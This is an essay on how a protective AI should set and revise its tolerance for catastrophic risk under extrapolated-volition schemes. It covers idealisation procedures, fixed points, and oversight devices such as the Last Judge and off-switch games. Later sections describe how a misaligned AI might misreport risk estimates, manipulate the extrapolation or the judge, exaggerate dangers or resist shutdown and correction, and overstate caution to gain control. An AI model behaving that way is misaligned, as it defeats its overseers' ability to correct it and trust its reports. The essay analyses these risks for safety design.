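David Enoch raised a more basic objection in 2005, that idealisation has no good rationale if idealised people have no independent fact to judge. We ask someone who can see a good clock for the time because their answer is likely to match the actual time. An idealised person could be a good judge of acceptable risk for the same reason, if there is an independent fact about how much risk is acceptable. But if the acceptable risk is whatever idealised people would accept, there is no such fact for their judgement to match.

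The objection has little force against correcting the voter's probabilities, because there is a fact for them to match. Sobel later gave a reply that also covers correcting the voter's beliefs about what the possible worlds would be like. He replied that people want things as they really are. Someone who wants the restricted world because of a false picture of it therefore doesn't clearly want the real one.

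Neither reply explains why the AI should make people calmer, give them more empathy or let them grow up together. Carlsmith similarly thinks that supporters of idealisation rely too much on examples of simple factual mistakes. In one of his examples, Alfred cares about the happiness of a puppy that is actually an unconscious robot, and his mistake is obvious. It's harder to say what has gone wrong when someone has conflicting desires and an idealising procedure favours one of them.

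A procedure that only corrected factual mistakes would therefore be easier to defend, but it would leave Dora's attitude to risk unchanged, along with most of the disagreement between Ana and Chloe about how good the restricted world is. The parts of CEV that could bring them into agreement are the ones that Enoch's objection makes hardest to justify.

### Choosing a procedure without choosing a limit

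Carlsmith argues that many idealising procedures may be equally good and still lead to different values, even if a person eventually learns the same things under each. The order in which someone reads books or meets friends may change the view of life they end up with. His own example is a novel that contains no falsehoods but regularly turns altruists into egoists. Its readers think it has opened their eyes, while people who haven't read it may think it brainwashes its readers.

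He doubts that the facts alone could determine which procedure is right. Asking people which they prefer doesn't settle it either, since they disagree and are often torn themselves. They could choose after being idealised, but idealising them already requires a procedure.

Builders could still reject some procedures for reasons unrelated to risk, for example because they give people false probabilities or only one side of an argument. Carlsmith also considers whether a method of persuasion would have worked with any message. If a simulated tutor could talk Dora into a limit of either 0.1% or 10%, depending only on its instructions, her agreement would mean very little. This test isn't decisive. Most people would have loved a different home town if they had grown up there, and few think that discredits their love. The same might be true of caution learned from parents.

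Among the remaining procedures, people could often guess which ones favoured them. Ana can see that an hour in a dying world would probably make people stricter, and Chloe can see that losing the fear of death would probably make them bolder. Yudkowsky imagines cautious al-Qaeda programmers who want the AI to extrapolate far enough for everyone to accept Islam. They don't know what the extrapolation will produce, but their hopes still affect how far they choose to extrapolate. Agreeing on a procedure before anyone has seen a result would reduce this problem but not remove it.

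Yudkowsky says that trying acceptable definitions of volition until one gives a result you like would be gerrymandering. He would allow the programmers about three tries. He would also let the AI vary how far it extrapolates and try a second order of evaluation, provided that it looked only for agreement, searched few options and didn't force people to agree. Carlsmith is more willing to judge a procedure by its results. He thinks that if his preferred way of reflecting made him give up something he cherished, he could count the loss against that way of reflecting.

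The two orders and four combining rules in the table gave risk limits from 0.25% to 1.5%, so even three tries could be too many, because a programmer could probably use them to get close to the limit they already wanted. Searching only for agreement isn't neutral either, since people might agree most under the procedure that frightened them most or put the most pressure on dissenters.

It seems reasonable to reject a procedure that produces a limit of 80%, since almost nobody would trust it. But this kind of check can't help us choose between procedures that give 0.5% and 1.5%. Anyone who preferred one of them for its result would be relying on a view they already had about how much risk to accept.

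### Agreement across procedures

The AI could instead run many procedures and act where their results agree. Carlsmith accepts that his idealised selves might disagree about a lot, but he expects almost none of them to want to eat as many bricks as possible. So devoting his life to eating bricks would be a mistake, even if there were no single correct version of him. Similarly, all eight results in the table would permit a technology with a 0.2% risk and forbid one with a 2% risk. They differ only for risks between 0.25% and 1.5%.

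However, the range depends on which procedures the AI includes. Adding the version of Ben without a fear of death raises the top of the range to 3.75%, and adding the adviser who looks down on ordinary lives raises it to 80%. The builders could leave the adviser out because she is too unlike the real person. But if they left out every procedure with an unusual result, the rest would agree only because the builders had selected them for agreement. Counting how many procedures support each answer doesn't help much, since someone could write eighteen slightly different versions of the same adviser.

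The procedures could also share a fault, such as relying on the same inaccurate model of human minds or removing the fear of death. Carlsmith worries about an idea that takes over every version of him as it becomes fully informed, yet is still in some sense wrong. Every procedure would then give the same answer, but their agreement would not be evidence that it was right.

Agreement among the procedures would be more convincing if they were likely to err in opposite directions. The builders could include one that keeps the fear of death and one that removes it, or one in which people reflect alone and one in which they reflect together. If every procedure led to a ban on a technology with a 5% risk, people who favoured different procedures could accept the ban without settling which procedure was best. They would still have to choose a procedure if the technology had a 1% risk and the procedures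 gave different answers.

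## The risk tolerance needed before the extrapolation is finished

Even if everyone accepts the builders' choice of extrapolation procedure, the procedure will take time to run and will produce only an estimate. So before the AI knows how much risk people would accept, it has to decide how long to keep extrapolating, how confident to be before acting on the result, and which dangers to allow in the meantime. Each of these decisions exposes people to some risk, and the AI therefore needs a starting risk tolerance to use until it has worked out people's considered tolerance.

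For example, an extrapolation might take ten years, and in its first week a laboratory might announce a technology with a 1% risk of catastrophe. If the AI bans the technology until the extrapolation is finished, it is using a risk limit below 1%, whereas allowing it means using a limit of at least 1%. The AI has to choose a limit before it knows people's volitions, because the laboratory wants an answer that week.

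### How confident the AI has to be

Yudkowsky didn't expect an AI to extrapolate anyone perfectly. In his example, the AI is 99% confident that 78% to 82% of people would agree, and he thought an estimate like that might be enough for it to write the next version of the procedure. But someone has to decide how much confidence is enough.

The right figure depends on what a mistake would cost. Suppose the AI has narrowed humanity's considered view down to two possibilities. Either people are like Ben, who values the restricted world at 98.5 and wants a limit of 1.5%, or they are like Ana, who values it at 99.9 and wants a limit of 0.1%. Permitting a technology with a 1% risk is worth 99 on either view. Compared with a ban, permission gains 0.5 points if people are like Ben and loses 0.9 if they are like Ana. If c is the AI's confidence that they are like Ben, an expected-utility maximiser permits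 the technology when

0.5 × c ≥ 0.9 × (1 − c),

which means when c is at least 64%. For a technology with a 1.4% risk the AI would need 93% confidence, and for one with a 0.2% risk only 7%. If the programmers demanded 99% every time, an AI that was 95% sure people were like Ben would still enforce Ana's limit.

The 64% threshold also holds only if the AI is neutral about risk. If the AI applied Dora's risk function, r(p) = p², to the possible gain of 0.5 and loss of 0.9, it would need 80% confidence. So the AI needs an attitude to risk before it can decide whether it has enough evidence about people's attitudes to risk.

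### When to stop

More extrapolation should make the AI less likely to misread people, but the world stays dangerous while it works. Suppose that acting on a first guess would carry a 4% chance of catastrophe, and that every ten years of further work halves this. Suppose also that dangers the AI doesn't yet consider itself entitled to suppress add 0.05% a year. The total risk is lowest, at roughly 2%, if the AI stops extrapolating after about 25 years.

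If the AI's starting tolerance is 1%, every option exceeds it. Even if its tolerance is higher, the point of lowest risk may not be the best time to stop. Stopping after 15 years would raise the total risk from about 2% to 2.2%, but people would live under temporary restrictions for ten fewer years. Whether to accept an extra 0.2 percentage points of risk for ten years of greater freedom is the kind of question the extrapolation is supposed to answer.

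Yudkowsky suggests extrapolating until people's wishes cohere, which would spare the programmers from choosing a number of years. But people may agree about risk for a while and then disagree again. Suppose there is a 5% chance in each simulated year that an accident frightens everyone into wanting a similar limit on risk. Over fifty simulated years, the chance of at least one such scare is 92%, so an AI that stopped at the first agreement would probably stop during a scare. The programmers could require the agreement to last for a set period, such as ten years, but they would then have to choose the length of that period.

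If the answer stays too unpredictable or contradictory, Yudkowsky wants the AI to leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in an orderly way rather than guess. This is sensible for an AI that hasn't started to govern anything, but if a protective AI shuts down, its restrictions end and the laboratory with the 1% risk can go ahead. The programmers would still have to decide how much unpredictability is too much, and a low threshold would leave people unprotected more often.

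### Beginning with a rough version

Yudkowsky's answer to this sort of problem is that the first version only has to be satisfactory. The programmers can work on it for years, and it can make obvious improvements to itself before it rewrites itself completely. He compares this to an AI that is just clever enough to improve its own code.

He agrees that the procedure can't rely on its own result. "You cannot ask what definition of flongy you would choose if you were flongier," he writes, using a made-up word for any quality the AI can't yet recognise. But you can ask what definition of wisdom you would choose if you knew more and thought faster. The AI can then ask the wiser person for a better definition and repeat the process with that definition until the answer stops changing.

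The same method works for risk, at least in outline. The AI can't ask Dora how much risk she would accept if she already had the right risk tolerance, so it can instead ask how much she would accept if she knew more. It can then adopt that limit and use it to decide how to carry out a longer extrapolation. If the longer extrapolation returns the same limit, the AI has reached a steady state.

This loop can be harmless. Suppose each round returns a limit of 0.9% plus a tenth of the limit the AI was using, perhaps because living under a limit makes people slightly more comfortable with it.

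| Starting tolerance | After one round | After two rounds | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.91% | 0.991% | 0.999% |
| 10% | 1.9% | 1.09% | 1.009% |

Both starting tolerances lead to 1%, and so would any other. The programmers' guess affects the early rounds, but each round removes nine tenths of its remaining influence. More generally, if changing the starting tolerance always changes the result of a round by a smaller amount, there can be only one steady state, because a round would leave two steady states as far apart as before.

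The initial guess can still do harm before its influence fades. An AI that started with a risk tolerance of 10% would allow a technology with a 5% risk during the first round, even if people's considered limit was 1%.

### Two limits that confirm themselves

Suppose the AI can run a short extrapolation that takes one year or a long one that takes fifty. Temporary restrictions keep the risk of catastrophe to 0.01% a year, so people face a total risk of 0.01% during the short extrapolation and about 0.5% during the long one. The AI prefers the long one because it is more informative, but runs it only if the 0.5% risk is within its current tolerance.

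After the short extrapolation, people have learned a lot about laboratory accidents and want a limit of 0.25%. After the long one, they have also learned what they would lose from decades of bans, and they want a limit of 1.5%.

| Starting tolerance | First extrapolation | Result | Next extrapolation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | short | 0.25% | short | 0.25% |
| 0.4% | short | 0.25% | short | 0.25% |
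| 0.6% | long | 1.5% | long | 1.5% |
| 3% | long | 1.5% | long | 1.5% |

An AI that starts with a limit of 0.4% never finds out that people would change their minds. When it checks its answer, its new limit of 0.25% rules out the long extrapolation, so it repeats the short one and gets 0.25% again. An AI that starts at 0.6% confirms its answer of 1.5% in the same way. Each AI has asked people what they want and followed their answer, but the programmers have in effect chosen between 0.25% and 1.5% by choosing the starting limit.

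(Checking isn't free either. Three long extrapolations in a row carry a total risk of about 1.5%, so an AI that treated 1.5% as the most total risk people would accept could check its answer only twice.)

If the two results were reversed, the AI's limit would never settle. With a limit of 0.25%, the AI would run the short extrapolation and raise its limit to 1.5%. It would then run the long one and lower its limit back to 0.25%.

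Yudkowsky didn't mind if different starting points led to different futures, as long as all of them were good to live in. He pointed out that a bird chirping outside the programmers' window could also have a huge effect on humanity's future. This attitude is reasonable when the choice is between two pleasant societies, but an AI's starting risk tolerance can also affect whether humanity survives. Suppose ten technologies arrive, each with an independent 1% risk of extinction. The AI with the 0.25% limit bans them all. The AI with the 1.5% limit permits them all, which might lead to a better world for people to live in but carries a total extinction risk of nearly 10%.

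He also suggested that the AI might survey the possible starting points and the endpoints they lead to, and check whether one endpoint is clearly best, perhaps by extrapolating what humane philosophers would think of them. The AI would at least learn from the survey that there are two steady states. But to find the one at 1.5%, it would have to run the long extrapolation or predict the result by a method that takes less computation, and the philosophers might prefer different endpoints depending on how far the AI had extrapolated them.

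Another solution is to ask the people from the short extrapolation whether they would accept a further risk of 0.5% to find out if their limit is wrong. They could want a limit of 0.25% for new technologies and still think finding out is worth this risk. But they might refuse, since someone with Dora's attitude sometimes turns down information even when getting it carries no risk.

It may be better to give the AI two starting tolerances. A low one for new technologies would prevent most irreversible mistakes, and a higher one for the extrapolation would make the AI less likely to get stuck with the first answer it finds. The programmers would still have to choose both numbers, and a high tolerance for the extrapolation could expose people to risks they would never have agreed to.

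### Rules for choosing between rules

The AI might also be unsure whether to treat risk as Ben does or as Dora does. It then needs a rule for acting while it is unsure, and it may be unsure about that rule too. Philosophers have studied this regress mostly in cases of moral uncertainty. In *Metanormative Regress*, Tarsney considers someone who can't decide between utilitarianism and Kant's ethics when the two recommend different things. She could follow the theory she finds most probable, choose the option most likely to be permissible, or choose whatever is best on average across the theories. If she doubts all three rules, she seems to need a third level of rules to choose between them, and a fourth if she doubts those too.

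Some philosophers stop the regress by saying that she should do what the true moral theory requires, even if she can't know which theory is true. The equivalent instruction to a protective AI would be to use the correct risk tolerance whatever it believes, which programmers couldn't implement. Tarsney agrees that at least one principle has to apply to people whether or not they believe it, but he thinks it can be the enkratic principle, which says roughly that rational people do what they think they ought to do. A common way to make this precise is to choose the option with the highest expected value across the theories one takes seriously. That version isn't neutral about risk, because it handles uncertainty between Ben's rule and Dora's by applying Ben's.

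Philosophers have also looked for a fixed point, where going up another level no longer changes the answer. Suppose the AI is considering the technology with a 1% risk, and finds Ben's risk-neutral rule and Dora's cautious rule equally credible at every level. Permission is worth 99 by Ben's rule and 98.01 by Dora's. The AI can treat its uncertainty between those two values as another gamble and apply both rules to that, and so on:

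| Level | Value of permission by Ben's rule | Value of permission by Dora's rule |
|---|---|---|
| The risk of catastrophe | 99 | 98.01 |
| Uncertainty between the two values above | 98.505 | 98.26 |
| Uncertainty between those two | 98.38 | 98.32 |
| After many more levels | 98.34 | 98.34 |

The two rules still differ, but their results get closer at each level. This always happens when the AI takes a finite number of rules seriously, has the same confidence in each at every level, and uses only rules that respond smoothly to small changes and never let the highest or lowest value alone determine the result. The AI then reaches a definite answer without ever being certain which rule is right.

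The AI's decision depends on where it stops. The restricted world is worth 98.5, so if the AI went up one level and used Ben's rule there, it would permit the technology by a margin of 0.005. If it went any further, it would forbid the technology. Robinson (2025), in *The AI-design regress*, argues that people who design AI systems face a regress of this kind, and that existing strategies for dealing with it either stop at too arbitrary a point or are too difficult to implement.

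The fixed point also depends on how credible the AI initially finds each rule. The risk limit is about 0.90% if the AI is equally confident in both rules, 1.35% if it is 90% confident in Ben's, and 0.76% if it is 90% confident in Dora's. A very capable AI may judge the arguments better than people can, but if the arguments are as inconclusive as they look, its confidence may reflect its training as much as the quality of the arguments.

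Some rules prevent a sensible answer. If the AI has 1% confidence in maximin, which considers only the worst case, permission loses a further 1% of its value at every level and eventually becomes worthless. The AI would then ban anything with the slightest risk, despite having almost no confidence in maximin. If it also has some confidence in the opposite rule, which considers only the best case, the two extremes never move and there is no fixed point. The programmers could leave out such rules, but this would be another decision about risk made before humanity's volition had been extrapolated.

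### Attitudes that developers choose

In practice, the people who train the AI will set its starting risk tolerance, whether or not they mean to, because a trained system that chooses between gambles behaves as though it had some attitude to risk.

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) argues that companies should try to train AIs to be risk-averse about resources such as money and computing power, so that they would prefer $40 for certain to an even chance of $100 or nothing. The purpose is to protect people from the AI. A misaligned AI that was risk-neutral about resources and had a 50% chance of seizing the universe would cooperate only if people offered it more than half the universe, while a risk-averse one would cooperate for a small wage.

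The recommended utility function for wealth of w dollars is

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw),

where a higher α means more caution. With α at 0.01, the AI would rather have a 51% chance of $394 than a 50% chance of controlling the universe. Forethought thinks a wide range of values would work. If α is ten thousand times smaller, the necessary payment rises to about $3.94 million, which might still be affordable for very valuable work. If α is too high, the AI might steal $10 with near certainty instead of cooperating for a larger but less certain payment.

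This isn't meant to settle how much risk of extinction people should bear, and an AI could be very cautious about its own money while being reckless with everyone's lives. But training is imprecise, and caution about money might spread to other decisions. The function has the same shape as the one in Dietrich's rule, where the limit fell from 0.88% to about 0.0007% when the numbers for each world were multiplied by ten. The value of a world has no natural unit like the dollar, so developers who chose α with payments in mind wouldn't know what limit they had set for catastrophes.

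Forethought also thinks these preferences would probably be stable if the AI reflected on them. Stability is useful in a safeguard, since an AI that reasoned its way out of its caution would no longer be safe to bargain with. It is less desirable in a starting tolerance, because if the AI's caution affected how it extrapolated people's volition, reflection would give it no reason to notice the mistake.

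Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two ways to set the risk attitude of an AI that acts for someone. A proxy would copy its user's attitude, while an off-the-shelf tool would have one that its developers had chosen or tightly limited. They compare such systems to human agents such as personal assistants, who work out the terms with the client, and lawyers, who also have to follow the standards of their profession.

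A protective AI would have to start as a tool, using the attitude to risk its developers gave it, because at first it knows too little about people's considered attitudes to copy them. It is supposed to become a proxy, using humanity's attitude instead, once its estimate of that attitude is good enough. But at first it can judge what is good enough only by the developers' standard, and if that standard is very strict, the AI might never switch.

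Clatterbuck and colleagues note that developers also have their own interests at stake, because a reckless AI can expose them to legal, reputational and moral liability. This might make a company careful about ordinary accidents, since it can expect to be sued if its AI permits a technology that injures a few hundred people. But nobody would be left to sue after human extinction, so the threat of lawsuits gives the company much less reason to set the right limit on extinction risk.

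## Whether the AI can be the judge of its own limits

Suppose the developers choose a sensible starting tolerance, the extrapolation finishes, and the AI reports that people would accept a risk of up to 1.5%. The AI has then worked out the limit that should bind it. It will also estimate whether each new technology falls within that limit, and the way it governs will affect what people want later. If the AI is badly built, it may itself be the greatest danger the limit has to cover.

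These four problems have different causes. Where the cause is a conflict of interest, better alignment would remove it. Other problems would remain even if the AI were perfectly aligned, meaning here that it wants only to apply people's considered limit, though it may not know what that limit is.

### Estimating the risks

A limit of 1.5% has no effect until someone estimates how risky a technology is. Without changing the limit, an AI could permit a technology with a 3% risk by reporting the risk as 1.4%, or forbid one with a 0.5% risk by reporting it as 2%.

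An AI can judge its own limits without circular reasoning, because how dangerous a pathogen is doesn't depend on how much danger people accept. A misaligned AI has a conflict of interest. Even a perfectly aligned AI, which would report its honest estimate, could be wrong, and people would find it hard to tell. They could check its forecasts of common events against what happens, but nobody can collect a record like that for extinction. For example, if the AI gives each of 2,000 possible laboratory accidents a 1% chance, about 20 should happen, and 40 would suggest that it underestimates danger.

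A second team could build a separate AI to make the forecasts, so that the AI enforcing the limit had less control over them. But if both AIs had learned from the same data, they might make the same mistakes.

### Reading people's volitions

Armstrong (2015) points out in *Motivated Value Selection* that learning values differs from learning facts because the AI already has values while it learns. Those values can affect how willing it is to learn new ones and whether it tries to manipulate the process. Suppose an AI starts with a risk tolerance of 0.1% and treats it as a goal instead of a stopgap. It foresees that a long extrapolation would probably raise the limit to 1.5%. By its present standard, that limit would permit technologies up to fifteen times too dangerous, so it has a reason to cut the extrapolation short or to show people mostly accidents.

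Armstrong looks for designs that lack this motive. He finds a full solution for an AI that assigns probabilities to possible utility functions, though he warns that this design may be too restrictive.

Even with no conflict of interest, a perfectly aligned AI could misread people for lack of evidence. It might mistake the extra weight Dora gives to bad outcomes for confusion about probability, and nobody else would have a detailed enough model of her mind to correct it. Yudkowsky also worries about a systematic bias. The AI shouldn't simulate people in so much detail that the simulations become conscious, but cruder models might get some moral questions consistently wrong. For example, a model too simple to feel fear might poorly predict how much risk a frightened person would accept after thinking it over.

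### Changing the people it reads

A protective AI talks to people, decides what they may build and shapes the world their children grow up in. *Constructive Alignment* collects evidence that much simpler systems already influence what people feel and want. In an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users, changing what appeared in their feeds shifted the emotions they expressed, although nobody was trying to persuade them. The wording of a question can also affect the answer. People like a medical treatment better when they hear how many patients survive rather than how many die. An AI that asked about a 98.5% chance of survival might therefore get a looser risk limit than one that asked about a 1.5% chance of extinction.

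AI systems are also good at deliberate persuasion. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared them with human persuaders in nearly 19,000 conversations (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2026). On British policy questions, the AI systems moved people's opinions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than elite debaters who had prepared and stood to win cash prizes. When people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity, an AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for professional canvassers. People hardly noticed when a persuader's claims were inaccurate.

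Most of the change in opinion faded among people who answered again five to ten months later, with the AI systems' effect falling from 12.9 points to 1.9. That is reassuring about a single conversation, but a governing AI could talk to people every day. We can also learn little from the experiments about views on extinction, since people may hold those more or less firmly than their views about British policy.

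An AI with a stake in the limit has a conflict of interest. A perfectly aligned AI wouldn't manipulate anyone, but, as with future generations, what people come to want may still depend on how it governs. If people would approve of either a strict policy or a loose one after living under it, the AI can't choose between the two by predicting their approval.

The AI could use the views people held before it took over, but that is also a choice. *Constructive Alignment* describes work by Carroll and colleagues showing that existing training methods make such choices implicitly. Learning from demonstrations favours the preferences people start with, while training on human feedback favours those they have after interacting with the system. Carroll and colleagues also consider a cautious rule that lets an AI act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing by every preference people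 might come to have. Doing nothing always passes this test, but often few other actions do. A protective AI that followed the rule could ban hardly any technology, because people might come to prefer having it.

*Constructive Alignment* would let AI systems influence people within limits, one of which is that people should later endorse what happened. But the AI would have helped to form the preferences they judge by, so different policies might each pass. Someone also has to set a tolerance for each limit by deciding how much influence is too much.

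### Being one of the risks

Suppose the builders think there is a 5% chance that their AI is misaligned and will cause a catastrophe. They ask the AI for its own estimate, and it answers 0.1%. An aligned AI might well say this, but so might a misaligned one that wanted to keep running. If both are equally likely to give that answer, the builders should still think the chance is 5%, which is well above a risk limit of 1.5%.

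They might still be right to run it. If the chance of catastrophe without the AI is 10%, switching it off would make things worse. But the 10% figure may come from the AI too, and a misaligned AI would have a strong reason to exaggerate it.

A perfectly aligned AI has no conflict of interest in judging its own limits and can apply them to itself without contradiction. It might agree with the builders' doubts and ask them to switch it off. But it can't prove its good intentions by declaring them, so the builders need evidence from another source.

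### A judge who can only say yes or no

Yudkowsky suggests that a tolerant, broad-minded "Last Judge" might look at the outcome of the extrapolation before the programmers set the AI irrevocably in motion. The judge could only approve or reject the outcome, because editing it would mean personally deciding humanity's future. Yudkowsky's rule for programmers, "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not," similarly lets them stop the AI but not adjust its conclusions.

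He isn't sure that even one bit is safe, because it lets people from the past veto the future. He imagines showing the America of 2000 to people from 1800. Even most abolitionists would have been disgusted by interracial marriage, and some might have wondered whether ending slavery was a mistake if it led to that. A judge today might likewise reject a limit of 5% because she can't see why anyone would accept it, even though people who knew more would accept it.

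Arbital also describes the opposite danger. Ancient Greeks who inspected the result of their own CEV might reject it because it contained too few glorious deaths in battle. If they refused on principle to look, they might miss a programming error that led the AI to turn them into paperclips. It would be hard to tell checking a risk limit from interfering with it. Programmers who hoped for 1.5% would search harder for errors in the code if the answer was 0.25% than if it was 1.5%, and in a program that complicated they would probably find some.

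Arbital suggests that if the judge says no, the programmers should learn nothing else. To ensure this, she might sit in a room with explosives that go off if she rejects the result. This keeps the programmers from using what she saw to steer the next attempt, but it doesn't protect her. Arbital warns that a simulated future could contain material that takes over the mind of whoever looks at it.

Ordinary persuasion might be enough to sway the judge. Hackenburg and colleagues list influence over human auditors among the dangers of a misaligned AI. In their experiments, AI systems lost their advantage over specially coached debaters when the systems had to write at human speed and length. A judge might therefore be safer if the AI could send her only a few short messages instead of conversing freely, though she would also learn less about the future she was judging.

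The number of retries also affects how much influence the programmers have. Yudkowsky would allow three tries, which he calculates would give them 1.6 bits of influence over the future, since choosing one of three options takes log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits. If half of all reasonable procedures give a limit above 1%, a team that wants such a limit has an 88% chance of getting it within three tries. If only one procedure in ten does, the chance is 27% with three tries and 81% with sixteen.

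Even honest programmers should avoid many retries. Arbital points out that if a dozen attempts fail inspection and the next one passes, that attempt is probably just the first whose remaining flaws the inspection missed.

### What the judge could check

A judge could easily reject a risk limit of 40%, but she would have much more trouble checking a claim that informed people would accept 1.5% and not just 0.25%.

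Looking at the future wouldn't show a judge whether the AI's limit was right. If the AI permits ten technologies that each carry an independent 1% risk of extinction, there is a 90% chance that all of them go well, so a judge who sees one possible future will probably see people flourishing whether or not 1.5% was the right limit. The AI could show her a thousand futures, about 96 of which end in extinction. She would then understand what the limit involves, but she still wouldn't know whether informed people would accept it, and she might judge by whether she would accept it herself.

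She could test parts of the claim. The AI could predict how the limits of 1,000 volunteers would change after they spent a month studying the arguments on both sides, and an independent team could compare the prediction with the result. The team could also plant errors in copies of the extrapolation program, such as leaving out the case for caution, and see whether the AI found them. Yudkowsky wants evidence of this general kind. He wouldn't let an AI run irrevocably until its makers had verified that it was significantly better than they were at judging whether such a system works sensibly.

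An AI that failed these tests should be refused. One that passed would have shown only that it can predict what people will want after a month of reflection and find errors that other people planted. But the claim about 1.5% concerns what people would want after perhaps fifty years of reflection, with access to everything the AI knows. People who want 0.25% after a month might want 1.5% by then, or the AI might have made up the 1.5% figure.

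Suppose a correct extrapolation has a 95% chance of passing all the judge's tests, and one that gives 1.5% when the correct figure is 0.25% has a 90% chance. If the judge first thought the two equally likely, a pass would raise her confidence in the 1.5% figure only from 50% to 51%.

### The contributors' vote

In Arbital's other check, the extrapolated contributors vote on the result of extrapolating everyone. This guards against a majority who turn out to be selfish even after reflection. In Arbital's example, 90% of people would happily allow the ownership and abuse of artificial people, as long as they kept their own rights. Arbital argues that nobody could consistently object to leaving out people's selfish parts on the second attempt, because those parts would leave others out.

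Two details keep the vote from having too much influence. If people in the main extrapolation worry about the vote, the AI removes that worry so that they don't change their wishes to pass it. The AI also makes the contributors disregard any preference for the second attempt, so that they don't reject a tolerable result in the hope of a better one.

This procedure works better for cruelty than for disagreement about risk. Ana and Chloe both care about other people, but Ana wants a limit of 0.1% and Chloe wants 10%. If the contributors rejected a limit of 8%, leaving out people's selfish parts might lower it only to 7%. The contributors would probably reject that too, and the AI would shut down.

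The AI also works out how the contributors would vote. If it underestimates how much people mind extinction, it will probably make the same mistake about the contributors, and its simulations of them would then approve a limit that the real contributors would reject. The vote can protect one group of people from another, but it is a poor check on the AI. The Last Judge is at least a real person, so the AI doesn't have to simulate their answer.

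### Whether the AI would leave its off switch alone

The Last Judge decides only once, and people may notice a mistake later. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when an AI would let people correct it. In the paper's model, the AI can carry out a plan immediately, switch itself off, or tell a person the plan and wait for them to either let it go ahead or switch it off. The AI wants whatever is best for the person but is unsure what that is.

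Let U be the plan's value to the person, and let switching off be worth 0. A rational person stops only plans with a negative U, so waiting for the person's decision is worth the average of max(U, 0) over the possibilities. Without waiting, the AI can get at most the larger of U's average and 0. Waiting is never worse, and it is strictly better if the AI thinks the plan could be either good or bad.

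Suppose a protective AI plans to lift a ban on a technology with a 1% risk. As in the previous section, lifting the ban gains 0.5 points if people are like Ben and loses 0.9 if they are like Ana. For simplicity, the off switch only cancels the plan, so the ban stays in place.

| Confidence that people are like Ben | Lift the ban without asking | Ask someone who never errs | Ask someone who errs 10% of the time |
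|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.220 | 0.400 | 0.342 |
| 95% | 0.430 | 0.475 | 0.423 |
| 99% | 0.486 | 0.495 | 0.445 |
| 100% | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.450 |

At 80% confidence, the AI prefers to ask even someone who sometimes errs, but at 95% it would rather bypass that person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that an AI certain of what people want will defer only to a perfectly rational person. For example, they say a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

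Under CEV, living people may resemble the toddler. If they angrily demand 0.25% today, but the AI finds that they would accept 1.5% after fifty years of thought, it could treat their demand as the kind of mistake that extrapolation corrects.

The model also simplifies how people err and what they know. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the AI's belief about U is bell-shaped and that the person errs mostly when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls such assumptions typically unrealistic and works out the AI's choice for any pattern of beliefs and errors. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) lets the person and the AI each see only part of the situation, and finds that this gives the AI new incentives to disable the switch. For example, a protective AI might have safety data that a person couldn't take in before deciding, and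 expect her to make a veto she would regret if she understood the data.

Wanting to be switched off can be a problem too. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves that agents meeting some conditions that seem harmless will often try to stop people from pressing a shutdown button, or to make them press it, even when doing so sets back their other goals. An AI that wanted to be rid of its duties might frighten the judge into saying no.

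### When the AI thinks it has finished learning

In the off-switch model, the AI accepts correction because it still has something to learn from people. *Problem of fully updated deference* points out that an AI could do better by learning everything it can from them and then acting without them. Once it has "fully updated" on the evidence, it no longer has a reason to defer. It may even resist being switched off before then, because it expects to serve its target better after it finishes learning.

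This does no harm if the AI ends up with the right answer, but its builders might have defined the target wrongly. Suppose their definition of considered volition leaves out the fear of death, and leaving it out raises Ben's limit from 1.5% to 3.75%. When Ben protests, the AI learns nothing new, because it has already predicted his protest and attributed it to a fear that the definition excludes.

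Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. It is unsure only about the colour, so that is all people can correct it on. A protective AI might similarly be open to argument only about whether the limit is 3.7% or 3.8%.

The obvious repairs don't work well. If the builders make the AI believe that human behaviour is no evidence of which possible target is right, it no longer has a reason to trust what people do with the off switch. If they leave it with doubts that no evidence could resolve, it can average over the remaining possibilities and act on the result. *Problem of fully updated deference* concludes that the AI would need to believe that its reasoning about its target will go wrong however much it learns, and that people's attempts to stop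 it are a sign of this. Nobody has shown how to build that belief into an AI.

The post *Fully updated deference is not a strong argument* argues that critics put too much weight on this problem and that uncertainty has safety benefits a fixed goal lacks. A commenter replies that researchers hoped the AI's willingness to accept correction would mean they didn't have to specify perfectly how it learns values. Uncertainty can't remove that requirement, because once the AI has taken in all the evidence, everything depends on whether the builders specified the learning correctly. Until then, uncertainty can still be useful, because an AI that is 80% sure of people's limit has a reason to listen to them, and it may stay that unsure for years.

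### A bound that the AI can't loosen

Builders could set a fixed upper bound on the AI's risk limit instead of relying on its willingness to listen. With a bound of 2%, an extrapolated limit of 0.25% or 1.5% would take effect unchanged, while one of 10% would become 2%. The AI could lower the limit as it learned more about people, but nothing it concluded about them could raise the limit above 2%.

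The floor in *Position* is a constraint of this type, since even people's extrapolated wishes can't override it. *Position* answers the objection that the floor reflects its writer's culture by saying that each part has an outside standard to match. That is a good reason to require honest probabilities from a protective AI, but it doesn't support a bound of 2%, which has no such standard.

Because risks add up across technologies, the builders would probably want a bound on the total risk as well. Sometimes every option may break the bound, for instance if permitting a technology carries a 4% risk and banning it would cause wars that carry a 3% risk. Refusing to decide would leave the technology permitted, so the AI needs a further rule, such as choosing the option with the lower risk.

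The bound does not protect against false probabilities or stop the AI from being too strict. A stricter limit justifies more inspections and more control over laboratories, so an AI that wanted power might report that people are more cautious than they are. Builders worried about this would also need a bound on how much the AI may restrict people, and the two bounds could conflict.

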